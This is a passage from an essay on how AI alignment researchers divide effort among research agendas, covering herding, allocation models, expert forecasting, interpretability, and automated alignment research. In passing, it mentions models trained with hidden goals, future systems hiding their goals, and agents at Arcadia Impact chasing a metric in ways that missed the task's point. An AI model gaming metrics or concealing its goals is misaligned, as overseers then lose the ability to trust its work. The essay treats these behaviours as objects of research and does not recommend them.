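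The case for studying present models doesn't depend on certainty that dangerous systems will resemble them. Two of McLean's interviewees thought researchers should concentrate on that possibility however likely it was, because they can't yet study a system from some unknown future paradigm. A researcher who gives present methods only a 40% chance of leading to human-level AI could still reasonably spend all their time on them, if there were nothing useful to do yet about the alternatives.

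Experiments also produce the public information that breaks cascades. If an interpretability method fails to find a hidden goal that researchers deliberately trained into a model, everyone can read about the failure, including people who joined the agenda because their friends did. A mathematical framework for ideal agents might go years without a comparable test. Preferring work whose mistakes can be detected is a sensible response to uncertainty, and people who reason this way will tend to choose the same agendas without copying each other.

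The history of machine learning gives them another reason. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way. Any researcher can draw the same conclusion from this record.

Comparing alignment researchers' preferences with those of other communities is a rough check for herding. In one experiment that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in their 2021 review, people in several separate online music markets could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market had little correlation with its popularity in another, as one would expect if early downloads were partly luck and later visitors followed them. If alignment researchers' preferences arose in the same way, other communities should have different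 favourites.

Agreement among researchers about interpretability mostly doesn't show herding. Interpretability is the largest topic among safety papers at the main machine learning conferences, and most of those papers have no identifiable link to the organisations and funders of the AI safety community. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, however, are a minor topic there. This evidence is far from conclusive, because academics read the alignment community's work and have their own reasons to choose topics that are easy to publish. Still, it counts against the idea that a few well-known forum writers made interpretability popular.

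The opposing case is weakest where it relies on experiments with today's models. An experiment can show that a method finds planted goals in these models, but it is much weaker evidence about a future system that is trying to hide its goals. A thousand experiments with that limitation can increase everyone's confidence without addressing the main worry. Evidence also accumulates only where people work. An agenda with eight researchers produces little evidence either way, so it can look unpromising for years merely because nobody has tried it properly.

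Shared evidence probably explains much of the shift from theory to experiments, since the arrival of capable models was a large and public change. It explains less about why researchers prefer one kind of experiment to another. The evidence on that question is thinner, and people such as Cotra and Hubinger disagree, so imitation and incentives can influence those preferences more.

### What survey data could show

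The four explanations lead to different expectations about who should agree with whom.

| Comparison | Shared evidence | Imitation | Incentives | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior and junior researchers | Similar ratings if they know the same results | Juniors share leaders' ratings but can give fewer reasons | Juniors who still need jobs lean further towards agendas that are hiring | Senior ratings vary less, because dissenters have left |
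| Different employers | Small differences | People resemble their immediate colleagues | People favour what their employer funds or sells | Differences exist before people are hired |
| Early and late entrants | Everyone's ratings move when new results appear | Each cohort prefers what was popular when it entered | Ratings follow changes in funding | Individuals keep their views, and the average changes as people come and go |
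| Before and after talking to colleagues | Ratings move when people hear new reasons, towards or away from the majority | Ratings move towards the majority even without reasons | Little private change | Little change |

Readers can make the first comparison using AE Studio's public data, which they can filter by experience and by whether a respondent helps to lead an organisation. But only about 22 of the 125 respondents were leaders. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the share of leaders who liked an agenda would have to differ from everyone else's by about 23 percentage points to be clearly more than chance. The data can therefore rule out a large difference between leaders and other respondents, but not a moderate one.

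Comparing employers is harder. Naming an employer was optional, and respondents who did so listed about 25 organisations, an average of at most five people each. An analyst could group employers into companies, universities and non-profits, but this would hide differences between, say, an evaluations company and an interpretability company. O'Brien and colleagues published only group results, so their survey is of little use for this comparison.

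AE Studio's data also include how long people have been in the field, but one survey can't show why answers differ with experience. Suppose those with five years' experience like theory more than newcomers do. They may have entered when theory was popular, learned something since, or been the ones who didn't give up. Telling these apart would require surveying the same people every year or two, including those who leave the field. None of the four surveys has done this. Such a study could also test Hubinger's account. If it is right, people who entered around 2020 should have moved towards experiments themselves, rather than only been outnumbered by newcomers.

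Sudden shifts in which agendas are popular, such as the companies' recent interest in controlling untrusted models, don't show whether researchers are herding either. Good new evidence would cause such shifts, but a single influential result would also easily sway researchers who had been copying one another. AE Studio's respondents predicted the ranking of agendas accurately, but this doesn't settle the question, because a consensus is equally easy to predict whether researchers copied it or reasoned their way to it.

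The most direct test of herding would be to collect researchers' ratings of agendas before and after they talk to their colleagues, but no survey has done this. A training programme could run such a test cheaply. On the first day, before meeting their mentors, participants would privately rate a list of agendas. The organisers would then randomly show half of them established researchers' average ratings, without reasons, and the other half the best arguments and results for each agenda, without names or ratings. Everyone would then rate the agendas again. If the averages changed people's ratings about as much as the arguments and results did, imitation would be a plausible explanation for agreement in the field.

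Moving towards the average can be reasonable, because a newcomer's colleagues know things that the newcomer doesn't. The survey should therefore ask respondents both what their own evidence suggests about each agenda and what they believe after taking other people's views into account. In the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, everybody after Bob would work on the wrong agenda if a cascade formed on it, but about 60% of them would name the other agenda when asked what their own evidence suggests.

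## How should effort be divided among agendas of uncertain promise?

How many researchers each agenda should get depends on how promising it is, how quickly the benefit of adding researchers falls, and whether the agendas would fail for the same reasons. A ranking by promise covers only the first of these, so even if interpretability is twice as promising as theory, it shouldn't necessarily get all the researchers, or twice as many. In most versions of the simple model below, a low-rated agenda should get some researchers, though sometimes very few.

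### Why a field should back more than its favourite

Philosophers call this problem the division of cognitive labour. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) introduced it with an imagined example set in 1787, when the phlogiston theory of burning was competing with Lavoisier's new chemistry. In the example, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch at once. Each chemist is being reasonable, but at every moment nobody is working on a theory that has a 49% chance of being right.

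Something like this nearly happened to continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

Surveys should distinguish between believing in an agenda and working on it. A researcher can rate interpretability above theory and still do more good working on theory, because of how other researchers are dividing their effort.

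Kitcher's argument assumes that people can recognise a right answer, but alignment researchers may not be able to. Suppose two agendas each produce a method that passes every test, but only one method would still work on a much more capable system. Funding both agendas doesn't help if developers then choose the wrong method. The chances of success below must therefore refer to success that people could recognise and use.

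### A worked example

Suppose a field has 300 researchers and two agendas. Agenda A succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − e^(−n/100)) if n people work on it, and agenda B succeeds with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−m/100)) if m people do. The ceilings, 0.4 and 0.2, are the chances that each approach could work at all, however many people tried it. The rest of each formula describes diminishing returns, and the first 69 people bring an agenda halfway to its ceiling. The agendas succeed or fail independently, and one success is enough.

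| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 38.0% |
| 250 | 50 | 41.7% |
| 199 | 101 | 42.9% |
| 150 | 150 | 41.8% |
| 0 | 300 | 19.0% |

To find the best split, compare what one more person would add to each agenda. When all 300 work on A, the last of them adds only 0.02 percentage points to the field's chance of success, while the first person on B would add 0.12. People should keep moving until the two gains are equal. Someone who joins A makes a difference only if B fails, and vice versa, so the condition is

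(slope of A's curve) × (chance that B fails) = (slope of B's curve) × (chance that A fails)

For these curves, it simplifies to

n − m = 100 × ln(odds of A / odds of B)

Here the ceilings give odds of 0.4/0.6 for A and 0.2/0.8 for B. The ratio of these odds is 2.67, so A should have about 98 more people than B, with 199 on A and 101 on B.

The gap of 98 doesn't depend on the size of the field. The first 98 researchers should all work on A, and after that each agenda should get half of any newcomers. With 600 researchers, the best split would be 349 and 251. The best split for 300 is therefore close to the two-to-one ratio of the ceilings only by coincidence, and funding agendas in proportion to their scores would not generally give the best split.

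The chance of success also changes little near the best split. Any split from 150/150 to 250/50 comes within about 1.2 percentage points of the maximum. A funder doesn't need precise estimates to do much better than putting everyone on A.

This supports assigning some people to low-rated agendas, unless their ceilings are very low. If B's ceiling were 4% instead of 20%, the formula would still assign it about 11 people, but they would raise the field's chance of success by only 0.03 points. An error in any of the estimates would matter more than that. Below a ceiling of about 3%, B should get nobody.

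Kitcher derived a similar formula, but assumed for simplicity that at most one of the two methods could succeed. Under that assumption, B should get more people, about 115, because it can succeed only when A fails.

### Would researchers spread out on their own?

If researchers all want to be on the winning team, they will all join A. Kitcher suggested that a selfish wish for credit could lead to a better result. Suppose everyone on the winning agenda has an equal chance at a prize, and if both agendas succeed, each is equally likely to be first. Some people will then move from A to B, where fewer competitors give them a better chance at the prize. In the example, they stop moving when about 264 people are on A and 36 are on B. The field's chance of success is then 41%, which achieves about 60% of the possible improvement over putting everyone on A.

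Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used the same kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Repeating a discovery adds little for society, so giving little credit for it encourages people to try something else. Strevens also considered a scheme called Marge, which rewards each scientist for how much they raise their own project's chance of success. Under Marge, about 185 people in the example would work on A and 115 on B, giving a 42.8% chance of success, but somebody would have to measure each person's contribution.

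Competition for credit can still leave too many people on similar projects. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) explain in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that when one team chooses a more unusual approach, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in cases where the first team fails. This benefits society, but the first team gets no reward for it.

To divide effort well, researchers also need to know what others are working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal payoffs and equal ceilings, one of which needed more people. The scientists were scattered over a 35-by-35 grid and could see only the choices of others within a set distance. When they could see everyone's choices, they divided themselves well. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the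 easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. Alignment researchers may have similar trouble, since published headcounts for the same agenda can differ by a factor of three.

Credit does not always go to whoever was first. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) give the example of the economist Thomas Schelling, who is famous for a model of segregation that James Sakoda had anticipated. They argue that credit tends to accumulate among well-connected people, which can push researchers away from the best division of effort.

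Credit is probably an even weaker guide in alignment, because researchers may never agree that someone has solved the problem. Jobs and grants matter more, and most of the jobs are in established agendas. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that institutions, as well as individual incentives, affect how scientists divide their effort. A few funders have enough influence to correct or cause a poor division of effort in alignment research.

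### Keeping an agenda alive long enough

So far the chances have stayed fixed while people worked. In practice, researchers change their minds as results come in, and a few unlucky results can end a good agenda early. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, illustrates this with four medical researchers who must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact better:

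1. They start out giving the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. The two who give it more than 50% try it.
2. Both get mildly disappointing results by bad luck, which happens 16% of the time.
3. All four see both results. Their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%.
4. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is the better bet, so nobody tries it again. Using the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so the mistake is permanent.

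Without seeing the other's result, the most optimistic researcher would have estimated about 56% and continued. These researchers go wrong even though they share all their evidence, unlike people in an information cascade.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, everyone saw everyone's results, and in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. The rings found the better option more often but took longer. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) reports that groups of ten were about five times faster when everyone was connected.

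*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the benefit of less communication mostly disappeared, so it would be a mistake to conclude that alignment researchers should stop reading each other's work. Zollman had used success rates of 50% for the old option and 50.1% for the new one. With ten researchers each making 1,000 trials per round, the benefit was under two percentage points when the new option's rate was 51%, and gone by 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the fully connected group was right 99.1% of the time and needed an average of 20 rounds, while the ring was always right but needed 1,977.

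The effect appears only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, or the options are nearly equal. Some alignment agendas may well fit this description, with perhaps ten people and no clear test of success. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out better remedies than hiding results. Some researchers can keep testing an option that looks slightly worse, and the field can ask for more data before it gives up on an option.

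In all these models, groups needed temporary diversity, meaning that they had to keep several options open for a while before settling on one. In a second paper, from 2010, Zollman found that either stubborn researchers or poor communication can provide this diversity, but that a group with both may never agree. For a funder, this favours giving a small agenda a few years of secure support, with a date for deciding whether to continue.

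### When agendas fail for the same reason

A second agenda is most useful when it can succeed where the first fails. The next table keeps the ceilings at 40% and 20% but changes how the two agendas are related. Putting everyone on A gives 38.0% in every row.

| Relation between A and B | Chance that B could work if A can't | Best split (A, B) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one could work | 33% | 185, 115 | 47.4% |
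| Independent | 20% | 199, 101 | 42.9% |
| 50% chance of an obstacle that defeats both | 7% | 240, 60 | 38.8% |
| B could work only if A could | 0% | 300, 0 | 38.0% |

Agenda B is equally promising in every row, yet the number of people it should get ranges from 115 to zero. In the third row, moving 60 people to B raises the field's chance of success by less than one percentage point.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques, including human feedback, debate and interpretability-based methods, against seven ways in which a technique could fail. It tentatively concludes that, although the techniques do differ, many of the failures are shared. For example, developers might refuse to use any safe method that makes their products worse, or capabilities might jump past the level at which a method works.

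Dung and Mai are mainly concerned with using several safeguards at once, but similar arithmetic applies to dividing effort among agendas. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail in exactly the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons.

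The best argument for funding some low-rated agendas is that they don't share the assumptions of popular ones, and this is also a good criterion for choosing among them. Many experimental agendas assume that future systems will resemble present ones. A theory that doesn't need that assumption could be valuable even if the most it could achieve is modest. But a low rating doesn't show that an agenda is different in this way. A neglected idea for fine-tuning present models may rest on the same assumption as the popular ones, and would then add very little. AE Studio's case for neglected approaches is therefore much stronger for some of them than for others.

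### When an agenda needs a minimum team

Some research achieves almost nothing until enough people are doing it. Suppose B is useless with fewer than 80 people but otherwise follows the same curve. The best split is still 199 people on A and 101 on B. But a cautious funder who moves only 40 people to B lowers the field's chance of success from 38.0% to 37.0%, because A loses 40 people and B gains nothing. If B needed 150 people, an even split would still be better than putting everyone on A, with a 41.8% chance of success. If B needed more than about 200, everyone should work on A.

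So a minimum size weakens the case for many small bets. It can strengthen the case for one large bet on a low-rated agenda, particularly if people rate it low because they have only seen it fail with a small team. The IAPS tractability question would miss such agendas because of its $10 million limit. A small pilot may still be worth funding if it would show whether the larger team could succeed, but the funder shouldn't expect the pilot itself to solve the problem.

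Individual researchers can't fix this, since the first person to leave A would accomplish nothing. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors can help, because one who changes agendas takes a whole group along. A new organisation, such as the theoretical non-profit Sequent, can do the same, though nobody knows whether Sequent's planned size is above the minimum.

### When a deadline is near

Suppose the original curves describe what researchers could achieve in five years, and progress is proportional to the total time they put in. With less time, each agenda is further from its ceiling, so returns have diminished less and there is less reason to leave A.

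| Time left | Best split (A, B) |
|---|---|
| Five years | 199, 101 |
| Two years | 273, 27 |
| Less than about 20 months | 300, 0 |

With one year left, putting everyone on A gives an 18.0% chance of success, compared with 16.3% for a 200–100 split. AI systems that do alignment research would favor splitting people between agendas, because they increase the amount of work that can be done in the time left.

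This seems to support people who expect AGI soon and want to concentrate on the leading agendas, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that A and B progress at the same speed. If five years' work on B could be done in one, about 170 people on A and 130 on B would give a 24% chance. A deadline favours fast agendas, which may not be the highest-rated ones, and is a particular problem for slow theoretical programmes.

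The other assumption is that everyone knows the deadline. If the deadline is equally likely to be one year or five years away, and nobody can change agendas later, the best plan still puts nearly 80 people on B. Research is more likely to succeed with more time, so the five-year possibility influences the plan more. A researcher who thinks AGI will probably, but not certainly, arrive next year can still support a fair amount of slower work.

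Deadlines also affect how much researchers should communicate. Zollman's ring networks were more reliable but slower, and researchers with little time can't wait for hundreds of rounds of evidence.

### When several agendas must succeed

In every case so far, one success was enough, but some agendas depend on the success of others. An evaluation that reveals a dangerous ability doesn't prevent harm unless someone also has a working safeguard. A well-aligned model may not stay that way if thieves can copy its weights and retrain it.

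If A and B must both succeed, the field's chance of success is the product of their probabilities, so putting everyone on A gives no chance. The best split is 150 and 150, which gives 4.8%, compared with 4.4% for 200 and 100. The ceilings don't affect the best split, because they multiply the result by 8% (0.4 × 0.2) however the researchers are divided. B should therefore get half the researchers even though it is only half as promising. If B needed more people than A to make the same progress, it should get more than half.

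A ranking by promise can therefore be badly misleading for necessary agendas. Specialists in the IAPS survey gave several areas of security low promise scores because they thought these areas, though important, were hard to advance. If other safety work fails without good security, that difficulty is a reason to put more people on security. But 4.8% is far below the 42.9% available when either agenda would be enough. A field in this position should look hard for an approach that doesn't need both parts to work, and supporters of a low-rated agenda should have to explain why nothing can replace it.

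### What a survey would need to ask

To use the model, a survey would need to start with a definition of success, such as a method that reliably detects a specified kind of deception. It would then need answers to these questions about each agenda:

- What is the chance that it could succeed with plenty of people and time?
- How many people, working for how long, would bring it halfway to that chance?
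- Is there a team size below which it would achieve almost nothing?
- Would its success be enough, or would other agendas have to succeed too?
- If the leading agenda turned out to be unworkable, what is the chance that this one could still work?

None of the four surveys asked for these quantities, although the IAPS question about tractability comes closest to measuring the value of extra effort. None of them asked whether agendas would fail together, and the table of relations between A and B shows how much that matters.

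Asking about every pair of agendas is feasible for AE Studio's four groups, which form six pairs, but the 105 areas in the IAPS survey form 5,460. It would be more practical to list a few shared obstacles, as Dung and Mai did, and ask which of them would make each area fail. With seven obstacles, that would take 735 judgements, which specialists could divide among themselves.

A funder with a small budget could ask respondents only how many percentage points ten more people on each agenda would add to the field's chance of success, given how researchers are divided now. In the original example, with 250 people on A and 50 on B, the right answers are about 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so the next ten should join B. This identifies the better use of a small grant, but it doesn't reveal the best overall division and would miss an agenda that needs a large team.

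Headcounts can't replace these estimates. In 2025, about 222 full-time equivalents worked on evaluations and interpretability and 12 on theory. If these are treated as two independent agendas and the first has a ceiling of 40%, this division is right when theory's ceiling is about 7.5%, assuming returns diminish as in the original example. If returns diminish twice as fast, the division is right when theory's ceiling is about 1%, and a ceiling of 7.5% would mean that theory has far too few people.

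## Can experts tell in advance which research will succeed?

Nobody has checked whether alignment researchers' ratings predict which agendas succeed, and most of the ratings have no date or definition of success to check them against. In studies of similar judgements, researchers who read the same proposal often disagree about it, and reviewers' scores predict later results only weakly, especially among proposals that all look good.

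### How often researchers agree about a proposal

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a test of whether AI models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Nobody knew which proposals would have worked, so the test uses experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. Baig and colleagues produced these labels in four steps:

1. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety.
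2. Ten researchers with between six months' and four years' experience scored proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them scored each proposal.
3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair talked through its disagreements, and everyone then revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. They allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

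Each label is therefore one confident person's preference after a conversation with a colleague. To estimate how often other researchers would agree with the label, Baig and colleagues used the two people who had not talked to that person. They picked one of the two at random to supply a score for each proposal, and checked whether the labelled favourite got the higher score. It did 77% of the time, over 85 pairs. A stricter comparison, limited to cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs. The margin of error on the 77% would be about nine points if the 85 pairs were independent, but it is probably larger because the same proposals appear in more than one pair.

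The 77% applies to cases where someone was sure and saw a large difference. Before any filtering or discussion, researchers agreed about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all judgements and 68% among those that people still held with strong confidence.

The recorded conversations give some idea of why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A survey that only collects ratings can't separate these reasons. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Survey respondents may well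 have spent less time on each agenda, though they had often thought about it for years.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

The rate at which judges agree limits how accurate they can be, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. If one proposal in each pair is better, then exactly one of two judges is right when they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong when they agree. With 77% agreement, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5%, if they are wrong every time they agree, to 88.5%, if they are right every time they agree (77% plus half of the remaining 23%).

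Two judges can often agree on which project is better without being able to tell which will succeed. Under the usual assumption that judges make independent mistakes, two judges who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 77% when p is about 87%. But they would also agree 77% of the time if both simply preferred the more clearly written proposal and each identified it 87% of the time. If clear writing is unrelated to whether the research works, these judges would choose the better project only half the time.

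Alignment researchers probably share some mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about AI systems that do alignment research, but it also argues that human researchers share systematic biases, and that errors in work this hard to check can go unnoticed whoever does it. The close agreement among IAPS respondents about detecting latent capabilities could therefore be a shared mistake.

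The AI models did badly on the test. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the labels 60% of the time, and the other models Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range expected from guessing. Those others included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents, so being good at other tasks doesn't guarantee that a model can predict these researchers' preferences. The test doesn't show whether the models are also worse than people at choosing research, because nobody carried out the proposals.

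Two other tests use later events instead of preferences. *TastyBench* has models predict how fast papers will gather citations, though its creators suspect this measure is flawed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then scored the models on how closely their proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. Both tests reward predicting what a research community will do, so if researchers were herding towards a bad agenda, a model that predicted this would score very well.

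### Do reviewers' scores predict results?

Funders of medical research have records of both scores and results, but their reviewers also have trouble agreeing. *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. It found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality. However, all 25 applications had won funding, some only after revision, so they may have differed little in quality.

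Scores still have some predictive value. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, followed more than 130,000 grants that the institutes funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The association held after they controlled for applicants' earlier publications and grants.

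Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed these data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They found that, among the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the scores were poor at separating the more productive from the less productive. The two results are compatible because a relationship can hold across a wide range of quality and still be of little use for choosing among the leading applications, which is the choice funders usually face.

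Machine learning has a similar record. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference with the papers' later citations. Scores correlated with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

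If ratings of agendas work the same way, a very low score in the IAPS survey is more informative than the order of the top 15. But citations are a doubtful measure of success even for medical research, and a worse one for alignment, because a widely cited method might fail on the systems that matter most.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a better-defined outcome in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and recruited 25 experts to predict which had done better in benchmark tests. In natural language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time. Wen and colleagues also trained a model for the task, which was right 64.4% of the time when it used a tool to search for papers.

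This result gives the most reason to doubt expert ratings, though it doesn't apply directly to ratings of research agendas. Two published methods for the same task are often close in quality, so predicting which will do better may be harder than telling a promising agenda from a hopeless one. The task was easier in another respect, because these experts knew exactly what success meant and AE Studio's respondents did not.

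Opinions of an idea also change once somebody does the work, because a rating of an untried idea partly measures how good the idea sounds. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a language model. Other researchers then reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The model's ideas had scored higher than the experts' before anyone carried them out, but their scores fell significantly more afterwards, and the lead disappeared.

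### What has happened to interpretability since 2024

AE Studio's respondents ranked interpretability joint first in 2024. The most fashionable interpretability method at the time was the sparse autoencoder, a response to the apparent tendency of many neurons, the small units that make up a network, to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the leading explanation, called superposition, a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate this activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

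In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders and gave them lower priority. Simpler probes trained directly on the model's activity had worked better for detecting harmful requests. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists this update alongside a later DeepMind paper that argued for pragmatic interpretability, which applies lighter tools to particular safety problems. The review estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on pragmatic interpretability.

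In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the old image model made sense, but 99–100% did after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job.

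This differed sharply from the accepted view. As recently as August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), also of Anthropic, reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their measure differs from Cammarata's. They counted only the times when a neuron added both concepts together, but a neuron can also add one concept on one occasion and an unrelated concept on another.

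According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also sceptical, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, meaning only a few matter at a time. In the model they tested, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer made predictions only slightly worse. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.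 Even if each neuron is readable, the whole computation might be harder to follow in larger models.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to DeepMind's approach. It used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems.

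### Were the 2024 ratings right?

How well respondents predicted depends on what "promising" meant. They have done poorly so far if they were predicting that sparse autoencoders would be the way to make models safe, but fairly well if they were predicting that researchers would find some useful way to study a model's internals. Interpretability has continued despite the decline of a leading method because the name covers many methods. That breadth is a strength in a research field, but it makes a rating very hard to prove wrong.

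A fairer standard is what the field set out to do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a 2021 paper written in the hope of explaining existing safety problems, identifying new ones and perhaps anticipating those of future models. There has been progress on the first two aims, but the third is still mostly a hope. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has put significant effort into investigating real incidents, in which it often matters what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models.

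Interpretability should also have to beat simpler methods, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A similar comparison had disappointed DeepMind's team.

Respondents ranked interpretability and evaluations above theory, but even complete success in those areas would not show that the ranking was right. That would require knowing what theorists, who had a small fraction of the people, could have achieved with the same number. Respondents also rated interpretability and evaluations together, so the results of interpretability alone would test only half of the top rating.

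### AI agents against researchers' ideas

Anthropic's August 2026 study of AI agents as alignment researchers also tested human judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The study covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked on all ten, and the people contributed 30 ideas covering seven of them. Each person had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues then carried out the ideas.

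In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. On three of the failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

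Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result, while the people could not revise the ideas they submitted. The highest of many scores is also partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of five points, the best score would be about 13 points too high on average, and the best of four about five points too high. Luck of that size can't explain the gap on deception, and the agents' methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The agents' ability to try again probably explains much more than luck does.

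Starting from researchers' ideas did not help either. Chen and colleagues began 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. This is fairly strong evidence that an experienced researcher's first guess helps little when a test takes half an hour on one processor. Trying many ideas is then better than predicting which will work.

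Human judgement still affected the experiment in other ways. People chose the ten failures and the tests. The agents also relied partly on decades of other people's decisions about what to study, because they read the existing literature before starting and often settled on the most popular approach there. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of a technique from one earlier line of research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the score for sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once.

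Nobody in the study by Chen and colleagues had to choose an agenda. Chen and colleagues excluded problems such as scalable oversight because they lack a reliable score, but funders most need advice on these problems. A score can also be misleading. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents often pursued a metric in ways that missed the point of the task. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what the agents had done. Chen and colleagues add that their 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who might do better with more time and resources.

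### Ratings that time could prove wrong

Surveys could replace some ratings with conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast is a probability that something will happen by a certain date if a stated condition is met. If the condition isn't met, the question is cancelled and nobody gets a score. For interpretability, a survey might ask:

"If funders announce at least $10 million in new interpretability grants between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will auditors who can inspect models' internals correctly sort at least 32 of 40 test models by 30 June 2029, and at least six more than auditors who see only the models' outputs?"

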